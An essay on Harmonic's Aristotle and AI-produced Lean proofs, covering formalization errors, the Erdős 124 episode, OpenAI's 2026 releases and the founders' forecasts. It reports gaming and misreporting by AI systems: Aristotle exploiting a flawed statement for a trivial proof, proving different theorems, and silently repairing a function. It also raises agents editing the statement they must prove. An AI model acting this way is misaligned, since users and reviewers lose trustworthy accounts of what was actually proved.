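Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list can be proved to meet this specification, because its output contains no numbers. To rule this program out, the specification must also require the output to have the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, so that a program can't drop duplicates. Even this specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that took a century to sort ten numbers would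 satisfy it.

Some flaws are harder to spot than the one in `badSort`. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version in effect requires only that the two primes' sum minus the target be zero, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks that he ran, because the statement is true, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

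That was sabotage, but Aristotle has often made the same kind of mistake without it. In March 2026, the GitHub user igorrivin (2026) reported in *From 67% to 97%* on giving Aristotle 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's classic collection in analysis. It returned a complete, verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its Lean statements meant the same as the originals. About a third of the time, it had formalized a different theorem. A month earlier, Achim had described using Aristotle as "an experience where the output is always correct".

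Someone who supplies their own Lean statement avoids this problem. But Harmonic built autoformalization for people who can't.

### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems, and it produced a proof in Lean within hours. Tenev posted on X that "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", as Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) reported.

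The problem is about sums of powers. Take a few whole numbers, say 3, 4 and 7, and list all their powers, starting with 1 each time:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

The problem is to find which whole numbers you can make by adding up entries, using each entry at most once. The assumption is that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

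When the list includes the 1s, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. If a list starts at 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. To see that the list qualifies, call the next entry N. For each starting number d, the powers already used add up to (p − 1)/(d − 1), where p is the next unused power of d. Since p is at least N, this sum is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the starting numbers gives at least N − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1. So N exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

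Erdős and three co-authors posed a harder version in a 1996 paper. It leaves out the 1s and can leave out more of the small powers. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, so the conjecture is that only finitely many numbers can't be made. This version also needs a condition on common factors, since sums of even numbers are always even. Erdős omitted this condition when he restated the problem in two collections in 1997. The proof that Aristotle found settles only the easier version.

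In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Buzzard immediately asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that the proof was correct, that Erdős really had asked this question in at least one place, and that it was about as hard as a contest problem. The problem had been open for decades, but Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it, and he hadn't tried it himself. Mindplex quoted Terence Tao as saying that nobody had noticed the missing hypothesis until Alexeev used Aristotle. Noticing it was a service to mathematics, though a smaller one than Tenev's post suggested. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved one version of the problem and that the original was still open.

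Alexeev considered the Lean statement faithful to the conjecture on the website, and even slightly stronger. The mistake was already in the prose version and probably came from Erdős himself, so a perfect autoformalizer would have reproduced it. Finding it took someone who knew the 1996 paper, the kind of reviewer Tenev hoped the Lean certificate would make unnecessary.

Harmonic's news page claimed that Aristotle had helped to solve "multiple open Erdos problems". The mathematician John Baez counted three, and noted that for Problem 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

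### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. The release was close to the flood of AI mathematics that Achim had worried about, and it tested how far Lean could help. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

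Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can be easy. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging. Here the founders' thought experiment works as they hoped, because a specialist can read nine lines quickly.

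It helps a lot that Mathlib already had the definition. When it doesn't, someone has to write one, and a reviewer must check that too. In the 2025 forum thread, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither quantity. Vlad Tenev sees Aristotle's ability to build missing theory as it goes as a strength, but each definition it adds could be wrong.

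Buzzard wrote that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that by 12 November 2026 nobody had done them systematically for many of OpenAI's results. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the Lean code always covered the main theorem would have been wrong in roughly one case in eight.

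The release also provides some evidence in Lean's favor. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the papers in the release had no complete certificate anyway.

Even when the formal statement is correct, the written proof may differ from the one Lean checked. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in prose. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why is reading an argument that Lean never checked. Aristotle created a harmless mismatch of this kind when it repaired a faulty function in ChatGPT's draft without saying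 so. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinary papers go wrong.

A practical remedy is to have a person approve the statement before the AI starts. The research group Epoch AI did this for a benchmark of open conjectures. It took most of the formal statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, and Bloom reviewed the ones that Epoch's own system had translated. A program called Comparator then checks each submitted proof against the trusted statement. This works well, but it takes the time of people like Bloom.

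### Hallucination

In its first post, Harmonic treated hallucination as a defect. It said models were often as confident about wrong answers as about right ones, which made them unusable in most safety-critical applications. Formal reasoning, it said, would produce output "guaranteed to be correct". In February 2026 Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that hallucinations were "a key part of a reasoning system", because they let a model explore things that no human has written down. He thought it didn't make much sense to try to build a language model with no hallucinations. Tenev added that some of the most creative people hallucinate the most.

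The two positions are more compatible than they seem, since Lean catches the bad guesses in a proof. But when a user types a question in English, a language model also translates it into a Lean statement, and Lean checks only that the statement is well-formed, not that it matches what the user meant. If the model hallucinates a well-formed but wrong statement, Lean can still verify a proof of it, and the user receives a verified answer to a different question.

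### Danger

Tenev wasn't worried about safety because Aristotle could do so little. He expected the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, with models running on their own and calling other systems, and Aristotle wasn't going to send requests to anyone's Gmail account. He accepted that this would change once Harmonic connected the model to the outside world, but thought the company was probably not at "the danger frontier" and could learn from others' mistakes. Earlier in the conversation, he had looked forward to Aristotle running a spacecraft, like a benevolent HAL 9000.

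Limiting what a system can do is a sensible safety measure, but it doesn't limit what people do with the output. A Lean file could contain a correct proof that a widely used cipher is easy to break, and that file would be dangerous even if the system that wrote it couldn't take actions such as sending email.

The limits also loosened quickly. In March 2026, Harmonic released Aristotle Agent, which edits files. An agent that can edit a project may be able to change the statement it is supposed to prove, or a definition that the statement depends on. The obvious precaution is to keep a trusted copy of the statement where the agent can't reach it, and to check the finished proof against that copy.

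Machine-checked proofs don't address most worries about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. A model could prove theorems flawlessly for years and still have aims that show up only once it has access to a bank account. A proof that a program meets its specification is just as valid if the program is malware. Nobody knows how to write "give this patient honest advice" as a theorem. Harmonic promised much more than a proof checker can deliver when it wrote in 2024 that models with checkable reasoning would be "fundamentally safe".

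Advocates of verified software can reasonably reply that they don't need to solve any of this to make AI a lot safer. Nobody can yet read a model's motives reliably, so a method that works without knowing them is better. An untrusted system can write the code, and people can accept it only if it comes with a proof of the properties that matter. Tenev pointed to a web browser of about one and a half million lines that AI agents had written for the coding company Cursor, and asked who was going to find all the security holes in it. A specification can be far shorter than the program, so people can read and debate it. Once they get it right, it applies to every later version that an AI writes. Verified code would also close many of the security holes needed for the cyberattacks Tenev expects.

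The claim is convincing for a cryptography library, where experts can write down most of what they want. It is less convincing for a whole browser, which has to do thousands of things that nobody has specified exactly. Achim's autopilot controller is in between. Engineers can prove that it never becomes unstable, but the proof relies on equations for how the aircraft flies, which they still have to test against a real aircraft.

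## The founders' forecasts and what happened

Most of the founders' dated forecasts come from a round of quick questions in the last few minutes of their 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital. Tenev answered nearly all the questions about dates. When the hosts asked what year Harmonic would win the IMO, Achim said "Soon" twice, and Tenev said "Maybe 2024."

How bold that forecast was depends on when they recorded the interview, because the 2024 contest took place in mid-July. The transcript is undated. Tenev mentions Claude 3.5, which Anthropic first released in June 2024, so they recorded it no earlier than that. In February 2026 Labenz placed the interview "maybe 16 months ago", which points to about October 2024, after the contest Tenev was forecasting. But nobody in the interview mentions the silver-medal score that Google DeepMind announced on 25 July 2024, which would be a strange omission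 if they were discussing AI and the IMO after that date. They probably recorded it in late June or July, when the contest was at most a few weeks away.

Other forecasts come from the February 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution and from an interview with Achim published on 31 August 2026. Their status as of early December 2026 was as follows.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Outcome | Who achieved it |
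|---|---|---|---|
| Tenev, 2024 | Harmonic wins the IMO: "Maybe 2024" | Gold-medal level in July 2025 | Harmonic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Tenev, 2024 | Navier–Stokes "might be 2026" | Solved in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Tenev, 2024 | A Millennium problem by people and AI together: "I could see 2028" | 2026 | Levent Alpöge with Claude, if OpenAI's result counts as AI alone |
| Tenev, 2024 | A Millennium problem by AI alone: "I would guess 2029" | 2026, if directing the agents doesn't count as help | OpenAI |
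| Tenev, 2024 | Riemann hypothesis: "I'll give you 2029" | Proved in November 2026 | Alpöge with Claude |
| Tenev, 2024 | A rival to Terence Tao: "a couple of years away" | Roughly right | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Tenev, 2024 | Reliable autoformalization within several years | Not yet in March 2026, when a third of Aristotle's statements in one large test were wrong | – |
| Tenev, 2024 | Most new software verified in five to ten years | Due 2029 to 2034 | – |
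| Tenev, February 2026 | Proofs of 5,000 pages in five years | Over 250,000 pages in November 2026 | Alpöge with Claude |
| Achim, February 2026 | Competing theories for all physical phenomena by 2030 | Due 2030 | – |
| Achim, August 2026 | Millennium problems not quite approachable for current AI | Overtaken within days | OpenAI |
| Achim, August 2026 | Refutations will outrun proofs | Not in OpenAI's October 2026 release | – |

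Tenev's 2024 dates are inconsistent. He guessed 2028 or 2029 for a Millennium problem. Achim then asked whether they meant an easy one or a hard one, and Tenev offered 2026 for Navier–Stokes, which is a Millennium problem. Perhaps by "might be" he meant the earliest plausible date, not his best guess. Or perhaps 2028 and 2029 were his dates for Harmonic in particular, since the hosts had begun by asking when "you" would win the IMO. On that reading both forecasts are still open, though Harmonic has fewer problems left to choose from. The simplest explanation is that he answered quickly and didn't compare the dates.

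Achim's forecast for 2030 is the hardest to score. In Labenz's summary, every physical phenomenon would have several coherent explanations, and only increasingly exotic experiments could distinguish between them. Parts of physics are already like this. There are many theories of dark matter, for example, and not enough experiments to choose between them. Coherent explanations are also easy to produce, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points. A system could supply theories for everything without improving anyone's predictions. Achim's expectation that experiments would remain the limiting factor is more convincing, since proof cannot show which premises are true of the world.

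### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. When the density is constant they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity, which tends to smooth the motion out, and f an outside force. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official version offers four statements to prove. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D say that some smooth flow with a smooth outside force breaks down.

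On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. When the problem allows an outside force, any flow can be made to satisfy the equation by substituting it in and defining the force, f, as whatever is left over. But if the flow's speed becomes infinite, f will normally become infinite too, which the problem forbids. The hard part is finding a flow in which acceleration, pressure, viscosity and the transfer of momentum all become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

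OpenAI's flow starts from rest and becomes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Its energy stays finite because the fast central region shrinks. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so each time the speed doubles, the region's volume must fall to a quarter or less to keep its energy from growing.

This doesn't settle A or B. A fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest, so the example depends on the force. OpenAI did show that a flow can break down without an outside force, but for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. That took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. The result surprised the company, which then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to work from.

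The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. It reached its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

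It is debatable whether this was AI alone, in Tenev's terms. OpenAI's staff assigned different statements to different groups, moved agents around and passed the most useful insights from one group to another. Human mathematicians had also been getting close. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on an approach developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with help from Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down, in their case with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started pursuing Navier–Stokes after it learned of their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI acknowledged that rumors had prompted the effort, but said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was released. It also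 said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to train its models.

Achim's remark that Millennium problems were not quite approachable appeared the day before OpenAI launched the effort. He could hardly have known about a model that had been in training since 28 August. But he had told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that the speed of progress was "really just about how much compute you put in", and applying that principle would have led him to a better forecast. In early August OpenAI had published ten new results, which it estimated took about $2,000 of computing in total, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. It then spent at least several hundred times as much on one problem, using a better model.

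### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its predicted value. In August 2026 hardly anyone seemed to expect a proof soon. Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

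OpenAI's October release then ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the count of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, those limits are 10²¹ and 10¹², so the result still fell far short of the full hypothesis. Even so, Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

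On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

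Volunteers needed about a day to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they did:

- They used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly the one in Mathlib.
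- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

This closely resembles the thought experiment behind Harmonic, except that the real proof came after three years instead of ten and was more than twice as long as the imagined one. Tenev had told Sequoia Capital that a proof might run to "hundreds of pages, if not more".

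Formal output made the proof trustworthy, as the founders had hoped, but the proof was still hard to understand. The library is about eight times the size Achim gave for Mathlib in his TED talk. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, they were still looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

### Refutations and proofs

In the August interview, Achim also expected AI to refute conjectures faster than it proved them. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, and a machine can search candidates much faster than a person. That summer's results fitted this view. In May OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Announcements in late July said that the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture were also false. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*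 (2026) sorted the advances so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

The October release didn't fit, as Leech and colleagues counted counterexamples for 78 of its 372 problems (21%). The November result was a proof, not a refutation, of what *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) called "arguably the most famous open problem in all of mathematics".

Achim has a partial defense. Not every refutation is a simple counterexample, and Navier–Stokes supports him, since the agents found a breakdown rather than a proof that flows stay smooth. The share of refutations also depends on which problems a laboratory picks. OpenAI posed about 4,000 to its model, and a different set might have given a different share. But if refutations were outpacing proofs, they should make up more than a fifth of the results.

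### Achim's own test for superintelligence

Achim said in August that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a sign of MSI. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do since 1859, so on the plainest reading of his statement, the sign has appeared.

It is less clear that Claude is better at mathematics than all humans together, as his definition requires. Alpöge, a serious number theorist, described a discovery made with Claude, not by it. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated him and didn't mention Claude. How much each contributed matters, because a very good mathematician with a very good tool is different from a system that surpasses the whole profession. Winning on one problem, even this one, also doesn't mean being better at all of mathematics. OpenAI's model produced results on only about 9% of the problems in its October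 run, and some of those results covered only special cases. Few human mathematicians could match that, but mathematical work also includes choosing which questions are worth asking.

Achim doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he thinks the proof meets his test. If it does, Anthropic rather than Harmonic built the first mathematical superintelligence.

### What the forecasts can show about judgement

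Tenev's 2026 guess for Navier–Stokes is less impressive than it looks because he made many guesses. If someone who knew nothing picked a random year between 2025 and 2034 for each of six independent events, all of which were going to happen in that decade, the chance of at least one exact hit would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Tenev also said only "might be", so nobody would have held it against him if the problem had remained unsolved after 2026.

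The events involving Navier–Stokes, Riemann and a rival to Tao weren't independent, because all three came with the same few months of progress at two companies. They are closer to one test of Tenev's judgement than to three.

Tenev's best forecast in 2024 did not include a date. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 43% chance that AI, or people with significant help from AI, would solve the next Millennium problem, and Tenev thought that was too low. This was more informative than a date because he disagreed with a crowd, in a stated direction, about something that could have gone the other way. He also named the rival possibility, that Larry Guth, who had supervised his undergraduate thesis, might be on the path to solving the Riemann hypothesis. Tenev was right, but events with a 43% chance happen often, and he gave no probability of his own to score.

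Tenev sells mathematical AI, but he mostly underestimated how quickly it would advance in research mathematics. He was too optimistic by a year about the IMO, but too pessimistic by three years about the Riemann hypothesis and by far more about the length of proofs, even though he made that last forecast only nine months before Alpöge's announcement. Achim's cautious forecast in August 2026 was less accurate than Tenev's offhand guess two years earlier, despite all that Achim had learned in between. This is probably due more to how much depended on unreleased models than to which founder has better judgement.

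A much better test would be for the founders to make many forecasts, with probabilities, on questions fixed in advance. The benchmark of open problems that Harmonic made with the American Institute of Mathematics in July 2026 would suit this well. If either founder said what share of the problems he expected AI to solve by a given date, and how confident he was, other people could score his forecast.
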